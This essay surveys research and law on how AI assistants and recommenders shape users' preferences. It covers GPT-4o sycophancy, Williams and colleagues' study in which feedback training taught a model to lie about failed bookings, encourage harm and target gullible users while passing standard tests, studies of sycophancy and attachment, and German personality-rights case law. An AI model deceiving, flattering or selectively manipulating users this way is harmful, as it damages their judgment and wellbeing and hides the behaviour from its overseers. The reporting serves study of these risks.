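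Some users found GPT‑5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let customers choose among personalities. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When the company announced that it would retire GPT‑4o altogether in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some strongly objected. These users clearly have a strong preference for GPT‑4o, but it is hard to tell whether the model created that preference or attracted people who already wanted such company.

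### Training on simulated users

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested the same kind of training in a laboratory. They trained Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Manipulation here means winning approval by exploiting a weakness in the user's judgment or a gap in what she can see.

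The experiments used four settings in which a harmful reply could earn approval. In the first, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to raise doubts about the trip. In the third, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation higher if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever political view a question implied, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

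Few real users would reward all this, so Williams and colleagues reran the first setting with mostly users who wouldn't. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while others seemed independent. Only the first group gave approval for harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

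We should expect this from the objective, because a model that treats everyone alike loses some approval from one group or the other, while telling the groups apart lets it win approval from both. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, since it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

The remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues made ordinary safety training up to 75% of the data, with little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

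All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which replies would win their approval. The experiments therefore show what training does if a small minority rewards harmful answers, but not how large that minority is among real users. They also show little about preference change, because the simulated smoker makes one choice in a two-turn conversation and has no tastes that could last beyond it. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse.

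Later events supported part of the result. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users probably helped push GPT‑4o towards flattery, and OpenAI said the flattering version had passed most of its tests. But OpenAI did not report that the update had singled out susceptible people, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulations.

### What flattery does to judgment

The strongest evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the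 models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Half got a model that took their side about as often as leading commercial systems did, and half got one that didn't. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

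People who talked to the more agreeable model may have been less willing to apologize because they were more convinced they were right, without caring any less about the other person. Cheng and colleagues measured both conviction and willingness to apologize right after the chat, so the effect could have faded by the next morning. They also had no comparison group that skipped the chat, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves, including some who may have been right.

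The other two experiments partly address that last worry. They involved 1,605 participants and used invented versions of quarrels that the Reddit forum had already judged, and the flattering reply had an even larger effect. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. Labelling the adviser as a machine would therefore probably not protect users. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected, which is a concern because AI has a reputation for neutrality.

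Agreeable assistants may not always push people further into their own views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that after chats with a measurably sycophantic assistant, participants who had started out leaning in opposite directions moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together in what they believed other people would choose. They seem to have treated the conversation partly as information about others, not just as confirmation that they were right.

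How AI changes what people expect of each other may matter more than how it changes their beliefs about a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compared an assistant designed to support users' views with one that presented several perspectives. The effect in its title is closer to a preference than anything Cheng and colleagues measured, because a person who finds friends more tiring than before may start to want their company less.

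### Opinions, arguments and writing help

Agreement is pleasant, but it may not be the most effective way to change someone's mind. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT‑5 about a topic such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, and to seem extroverted or introverted.

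Eder and colleagues found that people rated a model as more competent, warmer, more trustworthy and more persuasive when it shared their opinion, and were more satisfied with it. But people changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Matching the model's personality to the user's had weak effects, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

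Some of this movement may not be due to the model, because people who give a strong answer once often give a milder one the next time, with or without a conversation in between. A milder second answer would count as movement towards the model's side if the model had disagreed, and away from it if the model had agreed. The study had no comparison group that talked to no model, so it is hard to know how much of the difference this explains. The average shift was also small, about 0.2 points towards the model's side, and Eder and colleagues measured it within minutes. The questions mostly asked about beliefs, such as whether space exploration improves our understanding of the universe.

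The manner of an answer matters as well as its side. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 Americans a series of claims and asked how strongly they believed each one, before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in how much detail they gave and how confident they sounded. The researchers put beliefs on a scale from −50 to 50 and calculated

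shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

where a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who starts at 20, reads an opposing response and ends at −10 has a shift of −1 × (−10 − 20) = 30, and has also changed sides.

Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. Overall, participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of responses and grew more confident in a view they shared with the AI in about 29%. In 19%, they moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on.

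On factual claims, the AI was always correct, and participants' agreement with it rose from 63% to 80%. Most people would welcome that influence. On matters of opinion, the researchers had the AI support people's initial view half the time and oppose it the other half. Agreement with the AI still rose from 50% to 65%, although the side it took had nothing to do with which view was better. Wu and colleagues took both measurements in the same sitting, so these too are short-term changes in belief, though some of the opinions surely involved values.

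The research that Eder and colleagues review suggests that language models are about as persuasive as people on political topics. A language model's arguments about carbon taxes and an assault weapons ban were as persuasive as human ones. In live debates, GPT‑4 was more persuasive when it had some demographic details about its opponent. The odds that the opponent came to agree more were then 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Political advertisements matched to the reader's personality also worked better than others, though only slightly for any one person.

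Writing help influences users less openly, because the user ends up making the argument herself. In the experiment with slanted writing suggestions, most participants didn't notice the slant even as it shifted their views. A thumbs-up from a user who hasn't noticed the influence therefore can't show whether she approves of it.

### A month with a warmer assistant

Those conversations were all short. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer study, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and varied how much its replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

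They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it produces text. This one made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim life experiences and show interest in the user. Multiplying the vector by 1 made these behaviors strongest, 0 left the model unchanged, and −1 made it cold and formal. Users can't easily override the vector by talking to the model, whereas they might override a written instruction that way.

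In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

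But they did become more attached to them. They felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also almost 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, after adjusting for their interest at the start. How much people wanted the AI no longer matched how much they liked it, as happens in some addictions, although the researchers say their participants did not resemble addicts. On average, using the warmer versions for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

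Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing preference change. Wanting an AI companion more than before is a change in preference, and random assignment makes it likely that the model caused it. However, Kirk and colleagues measured it as participants were leaving the study and losing a daily habit, and sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week. Nobody knows whether the wish survived a month without the assistant. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The warmer versions had no significant effect on their answers, so one pleasant conversation probably isn't enough to cause the change.

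Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also talked about emotional topics, as real users of companion chatbots do, there was one additional person for every 11.

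This complicates OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction, because the result depends on how the company measures it. A clingy model's advantage shrinks by more than half if the company asks people after a month how much they like the assistant, but the model may look increasingly better over time if the company instead counts how many people come back.

Memory ought to make these effects stronger, but the evidence that it does is limited. An assistant that remembers a user's politics can agree with her before she has said anything, and one that remembers her troubles can ask about them. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the four-week trial, half of the participants had an assistant with access to their earlier chats. They noticed that it remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had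 no effect on most measures. One possible reason is that warm models gave people the impression of being remembered even when they weren't.

OpenAI and MIT also ran a month-long study, of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but MIT Media Lab describes this as a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. A month is too short to test whether memory deepens an assistant's influence over many months. That claim is plausible, but for now it rests mostly on reasoning about how such systems work. A long memory can also lock an assistant in to a user's past. Yang points out that such an assistant gives too little weight to what she says now, whereas a sycophantic one gives it too much.

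### Whether people prefer the assistants that influence them most

A high rating would be as much a warning sign as a recommendation if people gave their best ratings to the assistants that influenced them most, and several of these results suggest that they do. The assistant that left participants more certain they were right in a quarrel was also the one people trusted more and were more willing to use again. An earlier version of that work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported that its responses were rated about 9% higher in quality. In the four-week trial, a moderately warm model was the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship, while the warmest model put people off.

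The experiment with opinionated assistants found the opposite, since people preferred the assistants that agreed with them but changed their opinions more after talking to those that didn't. Both findings can hold, because an assistant that shares someone's opinion has little room to change it but can make her more certain of it, or keep her from reconsidering it as she might have after talking to a blunt friend. A before-and-after survey may show no influence in either case.

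Training on approval therefore rewards an assistant for making users more certain of views they should have reconsidered, and it can penalize the assistant for changing their minds with good arguments. But an assistant's popularity is not evidence of manipulation, since people also like good teachers.

People may give better guidance when asked about principles instead of single answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked to describe how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter. These statements are close to meta-preferences, because they describe the kind of influence people are willing to accept. They conflict with what similar people reward in the moment.

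They cannot be used as a standard as they are, however. Some respondents understood truthfulness as citing sources, some as expert opinion and some as a willingness to voice unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human an assistant should seem. Their answers were short and probably reflected whatever they had recently heard about AI.

### What developers' rules require

Developers have written rules that don't depend on ratings. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to change their position merely to agree with a user, and never to steer the user towards the model's own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits Claude to legitimate ways of influencing people, such as evidence and sound argument, and forbids exploiting their psychological weaknesses. As a check, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong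 if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. It considers relying on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

These rules are better targets than a thumbs-up because they cover how the AI influences the user and what the user would think of that influence. They are easiest to apply to a single reply, but the wish for companionship in the four-week trial built up over about 20 conversations. A model that never lied to or pressured anyone might still produce some of that wish by being pleasant to talk to, and a user's attachment may itself lead her to endorse it.

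A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT‑4o update, but no release test measured it. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. The 11 models that sided with people in the wrong were also commercial products, and they endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. That testing predates Anthropic's constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution works.

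Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT‑5 better than GPT‑4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found clear improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Fortune reported that the later GPT‑5.2 had additional guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships users had formed with GPT‑4o. But across the industry, models became more relationship-seeking up to 2025. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released since 2023 for this trait on a ten-point scale and found a rise of almost one point a year.

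Most such tests ask a model a fixed set of questions and report its average behaviour. The models that Williams and colleagues trained could pass them because they misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it. The researchers recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which outsiders can do only if the developer gives them access.

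## The German right to free development of personality

Germany has a constitutional right that concerns how people develop. It is much harder to change than developers' own rules, which they can rewrite at any time. In the English text from FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, Article 2(1) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* gives every person "the right to free development of his personality", as long as they do not violate the rights of others, the constitutional order or the moral law.

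German judges have drawn two rights from this sentence. One, general freedom of action, protects doing or not doing almost anything. The Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether laws and the rulings of other courts comply with the constitution, has applied it to riding horses in the woods and feeding pigeons. It also protects staying up until three in the morning to watch videos. Gabriele Britz, then a law professor and later a judge at the Court, points out in *Freie Entfaltung durch Selbstdarstellung* (2007) that the Court has put this protection of outward conduct first since its Elfes judgment of 1957, and that most textbooks still do.

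The general right of personality is narrower and protects the basic conditions a person needs to form and keep an identity. The Court derives it from Article 2(1) read together with Article 1(1), which protects human dignity. Judges have used it to protect private life, reputation, personal data, and control over one's image and recorded words. The two rights can conflict. A law against feeds that reshape people's tastes might protect users' personalities, but it would also restrict their freedom to watch what they like.

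Free development of personality has different legal effects in other countries. Spain's constitution lists it as a foundation of political order rather than as a right that individuals can enforce directly. Colombia's constitution makes it a separate right, and the Constitutional Court relied on it in 1994 to strike down penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs for personal use. Mexico's Supreme Court derives the right from human dignity and has applied it to recreational cannabis. These drug cases are closer to Germany's freedom of action than to its right of personality. Brazil's general data protection law, which binds companies directly, includes free development of personality among its purposes.

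### How a court reasons

A judge who tests a law against the right of personality asks whether the right protects the complainant's interest, whether the law interferes with that interest, and whether the state can justify the interference. To be justified, the law must be proportionate, which means that it must pursue a legitimate purpose, help achieve it, restrict the right no more than necessary, and impose a burden that is reasonable given what it achieves. The right can therefore give way to strong competing interests, whereas human rights law protects inner thought absolutely.

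The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) applied these steps to the case of someone registered at birth as female who permanently identified as neither female nor male. The judges counted gender identity as a protected interest because it is usually a central part of a personality. The law interfered with it by requiring an entry for sex and allowing only "female", "male" or a blank. Leaving the entry blank did not solve the problem, because it suggested that the complainant had no gender or that someone had forgotten to fill in the form. The judges found no justification for this interference. A third entry would take nothing away from men and women, the cost of introducing it did not justify refusing it, and any confusion it caused already existed with blank entries. They held the law unconstitutional by seven votes to one.

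The judges also wrote that, because nobody develops independently of outside conditions, the right cannot protect people from everything that might impair their development. It applies where something specifically endangers that development, and only to parts of a personality that matter about as much as the freedoms the constitution protects by name. Like Hayek, the Court does not consider people injured just because others shape their wants, but it leaves room to object to particular ways of shaping them.

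It is harder to say when a feed specifically endangers someone's development. In the 2017 case, the judges could point to one legal requirement and one wrong entry. A feed influences someone through thousands of selections, almost all of them trivial. A taste for short clips is probably not important enough to qualify, but a change in someone's politics or understanding of her own mental health might be. A judge would still have to decide when the selections added up to a danger, and the Court's wording gives little guidance.

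### The 1983 census

In 1983 West Germany planned a census and intended to fine anyone who refused to answer. The questions covered religious affiliation, main source of income, education, rent and journey to work. The census law let officials use the answers to correct the civil registers, and let them pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local authorities. Many people objected, and several challenged the law in court.

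The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) explains why collecting data can restrict a person's freedom even if nobody misuses it. To determine her own life, a person must be able to decide what to do and act on that decision. Her decision depends partly on how she expects others to react, and their reactions depend on what they know about her. If she can't tell what they know, she can't judge the consequences of acting, so she may hold back. In the judgment's example, someone expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration and stays at home because of the risks. This limits her personal development and reduces participation in democracy.

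Computers made this worse, in the judges' view, because they can store records indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile of a person. The judges concluded that no data could be considered insignificant any longer. Their reasoning fits recommender systems well, since a few thousand pauses over videos may reveal a good deal about a person even though a single pause reveals very little.

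The judges derived from this reasoning a right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide who may have their personal data and for what purpose. The right has limits, since a person lives among others and information about her is also information about the world they share. The state can restrict it for an overriding public interest, if a clear and proportionate law allows this and includes safeguards. The judges accepted most of the census on these terms, though they demanded further safeguards. They struck down the comparison of census data with the civil registers and the transfers to ministries and local authorities, but allowed transfers for scientific research.

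The argument explains why a man who knows that his assistant remembers everything may avoid asking it about an illness. It explains the experiments on feeds and assistants less well, because the people in them mostly weren't holding back. A feed probably learns most from users who have forgotten that it is recording them. If a company told users exactly what it knows about them, it would remove the uncertainty that worried the judges, but it could still go on changing what those users want.

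The woman who stays away from the demonstration has also changed only her choice. She may still want to protest as much as before, though after years of staying away she may stop wanting to. The judges did mention lost opportunities for personal development, but their argument does not depend on any change in her preferences and offers no way to judge such a change.

### The right to leave one's past behind

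A later case comes closer to the problem of preference lock-in. Inside Privacy's *German Constitutional Court reshapes right to be forgotten* recounts that a man committed a murder in 1981 and the magazine Der Spiegel named him in several articles. In 1999 it put its archive online for free. According to FRA's summary of the case, "Right to be Forgotten I" (2019), the man left prison in 2002, and in 2012 Germany's highest civil court rejected his attempt to limit access to the coverage. The articles were practically the only prominent results in searches for his name.

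The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) unanimously overturned that ruling. The judges wrote that freedom involves forming, developing and changing one's beliefs and behaviour in contact with other people. People have no chance of a new beginning if others can always confront them with what they once thought, said or did. The judges therefore counted the possibility of being forgotten as part of "the temporal dimension of freedom". They also worried that the man might avoid meeting people at all if any new acquaintance could look him up, much like the citizen who stays away from the demonstration.

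The judges did not give him control over his reputation. Other people's free judgment also helps to form a personality, so nobody can demand that the internet show only what fits their self-image. The judges asked the civil courts to look for a compromise. Der Spiegel might, for example, keep the full articles in its archive but stop them from appearing in searches for the man's name. A publisher has to consider such steps only after the affected person complains and explains the harm.

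Several parts of this reasoning also apply to recommenders and assistants. An article that was lawful when published can later become unlawful, because the publisher must be able to justify it for as long as it stays available. By the same logic, a company that was entitled to learn a user's interests three years ago would still need a reason to act on them today. It would not have to delete the old data if giving it less weight was enough. The judges also thought old information was less harmful on review sites, where newer entries put it in perspective. Old clicks would likewise be less harmful in a user profile that gave more weight to recent statements.

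Amy Russell, who could not get rid of the ADHD videos after her diagnosis, seems to have this kind of complaint. But the murderer's neighbours could read about his past, whereas TikTok showed Russell's past interest mainly to her, and nobody else thought less of her for it. Being shown one's old interests every evening arguably also makes it harder to move on, perhaps harder than an acquaintance's opinion does. This argument extends the 2019 ruling, and the Court has not had to decide the question.

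The judges also said that anyone who wants to be forgotten should behave accordingly, so a former offender who keeps seeking publicity has a weaker claim. A platform could try the same argument against a user who says she is tired of a topic but keeps clicking on it. The argument is unfair to someone trying to break a habit, because the clicks are what she wants to leave behind. Her meta-preference is better evidence than her clicks of the person she is trying to become, and a system that counts only clicks would ignore it.

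A right to change does not oblige anyone to change, so the programmer who told his assistant not to write complete code, and wanted it to hold him to that, could waive its protection. The 2019 ruling provides no way to tell whether a new preference deserves more trust than the old one. If a year of recommendations from a feed has turned a viewer away from documentaries, her right to leave her past behind protects her new taste for clips as much as a taste she had found for herself.

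### Britz on the inner side of the right

Britz tries to explain what the right of personality is ultimately for. In her introduction, she calls its inner dimension hard to grasp, and she thinks the constitution's drafters already had trouble with it. During the drafting, someone suggested that personality develops largely outside the state's order. Courts and scholars then concentrated on outward behaviour, which is easier to regulate, and let the right grow case by case into a loose collection of protections.

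Her solution begins with an ambiguity in *Entfaltung*, the German word for development or unfolding. The word can mean living out a personality someone already has, which general freedom of action covers, or forming one, which the right of personality covers. The two are intertwined in practice, since people keep forming their personalities throughout life, partly by acting on them.

This rests on a theory of autonomy. A remote-controlled robot could have complete freedom of movement and still not be autonomous, because its actions do not come from its own idea of how to live. A person acts autonomously when she can relate her actions to an understanding of who she is, even if she sometimes acts against it. Britz adds that the person must have chosen this self, which requires being able to ask herself how she wants to live and what kind of person she wants to be. In AI terminology, this is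 close to having meta-preferences and being able to act on them.

Britz treats autonomy as a matter of degree and identity as something that people form together, partly in response to what others expect of them. The right therefore protects only the preconditions for choosing one's identity and cannot guarantee the result. According to the publisher's summary of the book, whose title it translates as *Free Development through One's Own Image*, the right serves to ensure "the individual's own share" in the social construction of identity. One way to secure that share is to give people some influence over how others see them. Britz treats data protection and bans on discrimination as two ways to do this, because both can limit the power of other people's preconceived images of a person.

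This describes what might be wrong with an influential feed much better than the census judgment does. In the invented example of a feed that made a user fond of provocative posts, the user supplied every click, but it would be odd to say she had much share in the outcome. She never considered whether to become someone who enjoys provocation, and nothing prompted her to. By contrast, a pupil whose teacher gives her a love of chemistry usually knows that the teacher is trying to interest her, hears the reasons and can drop the subject later.

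The difference is one of degree, and some good influences would score badly. Small children acquire most of their habits without reflecting on them, which is one reason German youth-media law has a separate test for children. Adults also pick up accents, tastes in food and religious feeling from the people around them without choosing them. If the test is whether a person could later reflect on a preference and reject it, these influences mostly pass, but so might the feed if it has a clear, working "not interested" button. If she must actually have reflected on it, very few of anyone's preferences pass. Britz's account also provides no unit for measuring a person's share. It is best understood as a statement of what the law should protect. Lawyers and engineers would still have to turn it into something they can check.

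### How the right reaches private companies

So far the right has applied mainly against the state. Article 1(3) of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (German History Intersections, 1949) binds the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. TikTok and OpenAI are none of these, so a user cannot simply claim that they violated her right to free development.

A user could argue that the state has failed to protect her. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law requires the state to protect dignity as well as respect it, and German courts recognise protective duties for other basic rights too. But the courts leave the legislature wide discretion over how to fulfil these duties, and generally find a breach only when it has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. Platforms and AI systems are already subject to considerable regulation, most of it from the EU. A user who thinks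 these rules are too weak would have trouble showing that they give her no real protection.

The other route is what German lawyers call indirect effect. A user sues the company under ordinary civil law, and the judge interprets that law in light of both sides' basic rights. The murderer sued Der Spiegel this way, under provisions of the Civil Code on injury and injunctions, and the judges had to balance his right of personality against the magazine's press freedom. Unlike the state, which has to justify collecting data, a company starts with its own freedom to gather and use information.

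In the 2019 ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court listed circumstances that strengthen a claim against a private party, such as its power, the importance of its service and how hard it is to avoid. The judges wrote that private companies now provide many basic services, and that people can hardly use them without giving up data, which the companies process with algorithms that outsiders cannot follow. The right to informational self-determination protects people when others use this data to assign them characteristics, types or profiles that they cannot control and that significantly affect their development. If a company has state-like dominance in a market, or provides the framework for public communication, the right may bind it as strictly as it binds the state.

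These remarks could almost describe a large recommender, but the judges did not need them to decide the case, which limits their use against recommenders. The judges held that informational self-determination was not at issue because the murderer objected to published articles, not to hidden processing of his data. The remarks show how the Court might reason about a feed, but they do not specify what a lower court should order.

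The route is weak for practical reasons too. A user has to notice the influence, find a suitable provision of civil law and show that the company has harmed her. The murderer could print out his search results, but a user whose tastes have drifted over two years has no comparable evidence and may not think anything is wrong. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a general problem with leaving people to enforce their own rights against AI systems, because opaque systems make harm hard to detect and prove, and it favours prevention instead. The murderer's case also took seven years to get from the highest civil court to a decision by the Constitutional Court, which sent it back for another hearing. Because the courts' balancing of interests depends on each claimant's circumstances,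 it gives little guidance to an engineer who has to approve a feed this month.

### From personality to data protection

The right has had more influence on companies through data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and to object to some uses of it. *Beyond Our Behavior* (Greene and Shmueli, 2020) traces these rights to informational self-determination and, through it, to free development of personality. The GDPR binds companies directly, and users can exercise their rights under it without showing that anyone has changed their tastes.

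The idea became narrower on its way into the GDPR, however. Orwat and colleagues distinguish two readings of informational self-determination. The first is control over one's data, and the second is protection of the freedom to form an identity that one can still regard as largely one's own. The GDPR mostly implements the first reading, and not very consistently, since it lets companies process some data without consent if they have a legitimate interest.

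The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A recommender could run entirely on the user's phone and never send her data anywhere. She would have excellent control over her data, and the system would do well on the technical measures of anonymity that engineers use to assess privacy. It could still learn that filling her feed with provocative posts would produce the most clicks. Orwat and colleagues therefore object to treating such measures as if they covered everything the right is meant to protect.

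Orwat and colleagues would like assessments of AI systems to cover effects on identity as well, but acknowledge that this first requires criteria. Judges developed the basic rights by deciding disputes after the event, when they knew all the circumstances, whereas a regulator who wants to test a system before release needs a general threshold. Setting that threshold means deciding how much influence on identity is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues think society should debate such choices openly instead of leaving them to technical standards.

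### Judging a recommender by a person's own story

Greene and Shmueli propose judging recommenders by *narrative accuracy*, which is how well a person's story about herself fits both the data a system holds about her and the recommendations she gets. A typical recommender reduces her to a list of numbers derived from her clicks and pauses, many of which she made without much thought. Greene and Shmueli fear that this thin version will gradually replace her fuller sense of who she is, and that she will mistake it for the truth.

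Greene and Shmueli propose letting users interpret their own behaviour. A system might tell a user that she did one thing and ask whether she meant another. A man who has watched twenty videos about divorce may be thinking of leaving his wife, or he may be writing a novel. His clicks would be the same either way, and only he can say which is right. Greene and Shmueli also consider it unjust for a platform to collect users' complaints about recommendations and then ignore them, because the platform is refusing to treat people as credible sources about themselves. Letting users interpret their behaviour would give them more say in how the system represents them, which is roughly what Britz means by a person's own share.

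The proposal works well for Russell. After her diagnosis, she no longer saw herself as looking for an explanation, but her feed still showed videos suited to someone who was. TikTok could have discovered the mismatch by asking her. The test would also catch some cases of preference lock-in that satisfaction scores miss, because someone can enjoy every video and still feel that the feed reflects who she used to be.

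A problem arises when a person's narrative about herself matches a feed that helped shape it. Before TikTok showed her videos about ADHD, Russell presumably did not describe herself as a person who might have it. The feed helped shape that part of her narrative, and its later recommendations fitted the narrative very well. Similarly, if the viewer who learned to prefer clips to documentaries now says she has no patience for long films, a feed full of clips matches her narrative perfectly. The feed has raised narrative accuracy in the same way it raised her satisfaction, by changing her.

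Greene and Shmueli limit which stories count, using two conditions from the philosopher Marya Schechtman. A person's narrative must roughly fit reality, and she must be able to explain her actions and thoughts. The reality condition helps with Russell, since a doctor confirmed the diagnosis, but not with the viewer. Her account of herself is true because the feed really has made her lose patience with long films. She may also explain her impatience fluently, perhaps in phrases she picked up from the clips.

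Assistants make the problem worse because they can suggest the story directly, by telling a user that he has always put others first or that his family has never understood him. If the participants in the sycophancy experiments had rated how well the agreeable model understood them, the ratings would have measured how well it had persuaded them, whether or not it was right.

A company that rewarded a system for narrative accuracy would also give it a new incentive to influence users. The system could score better by learning more about each user, or by encouraging users to adopt simple stories that its recommendations would easily fit. Similarly, predictions on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site could improve either through better modeling of readers or through changes that made readers more predictable. Greene and Shmueli discuss the danger that personal stories lose touch with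 any shared truth, but Schechtman's conditions address false or incoherent stories, not a true story that the system has produced.

A company could try to get self-descriptions that its system has influenced less. It might record how users describe themselves before they start using the system and compare later recommendations with that, but this holds them to their past, which the court warned against in its 2019 ruling. It might instead ask them after a month away from the system, or show them how their feed and self-descriptions have changed and ask whether they are happy with the change. Both seem better than asking mid-session, but a month away may not undo an acquired taste, and users can only answer with the values they have now.

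Narrative accuracy is therefore more useful for detecting problems with a system than for ruling them out. If a user says that her feed doesn't fit who she is, the company has a reason to investigate, although she may be wrong about herself. For example, a man who drinks too much may reject a recommendation about alcohol because he doesn't see himself as a drinker. But the company learns very little about how a feed came to fit a user from her saying that it fits her perfectly.

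## Laws that protect the developing child from media and chatbots

Britz asks how much a person has contributed to becoming who she is. Nobody expects a six-year-old to have contributed much, because her parents choose her language, religion and bedtime, and her school decides what she reads. A court couldn't object whenever somebody else shaped a child's preferences, since that is part of any upbringing. Laws about children therefore address who is doing the shaping, how, and what sort of adult it is meant to produce.

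These questions are easier to answer than those judges face under the right of personality. Germany's Basic Law gives parents the first right and duty to bring up their children, with the state watching over them. A company that wants a child to spend more hours in its app has no such role. Lawmakers can restrict its influence without deciding whether influence is bad in itself.

### Germany's test for media

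Two German laws contain a working test for whether media could harm a child's development into a personality that is *eigenverantwortlich* (able to take responsibility for itself) and *gemeinschaftsfähig* (able to live in a community). The Youth Protection Act covers films, games and other media, and a treaty between the German states covers broadcasting and online services. Both distinguish media that may "impair" this development from media that may "endanger" it, which is worse.

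Media that may impair development are unsuitable only for certain ages. Review committees at two industry bodies, the FSK for films and the USK for games, work with representatives of the states to set an age rating of 0, 6, 12, 16 or 18. Online providers must assess their own material and make sure that children in the affected age group do not normally come across it. For example, they can restrict it to late-night hours or add an age label that filtering software can read. A commission of the state media regulators checks whether they comply.

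A board at a federal agency keeps a list of media that may endanger development, such as works that glorify violence or incite racial hatred. In full session, the board has twelve members, drawn from the states and from groups such as teachers, churches, publishers and youth workers, and it needs a two-thirds majority to add a work. Shops may not advertise a listed work or sell it to minors, and websites may offer it only to verified adults. A listing lapses after 25 years unless the board renews it.

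The reviewers look at the work itself and predict its effect. They don't need to find a child it has harmed, because the law requires only that it be capable of harm. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this approach in 1990, in a case about the pornographic novel *Josefine Mutzenbacher*. The judges held that the legislature may act against a risk to young people even if scientists disagree about how such books affect them, but that the board must weigh the risk against artistic freedom.

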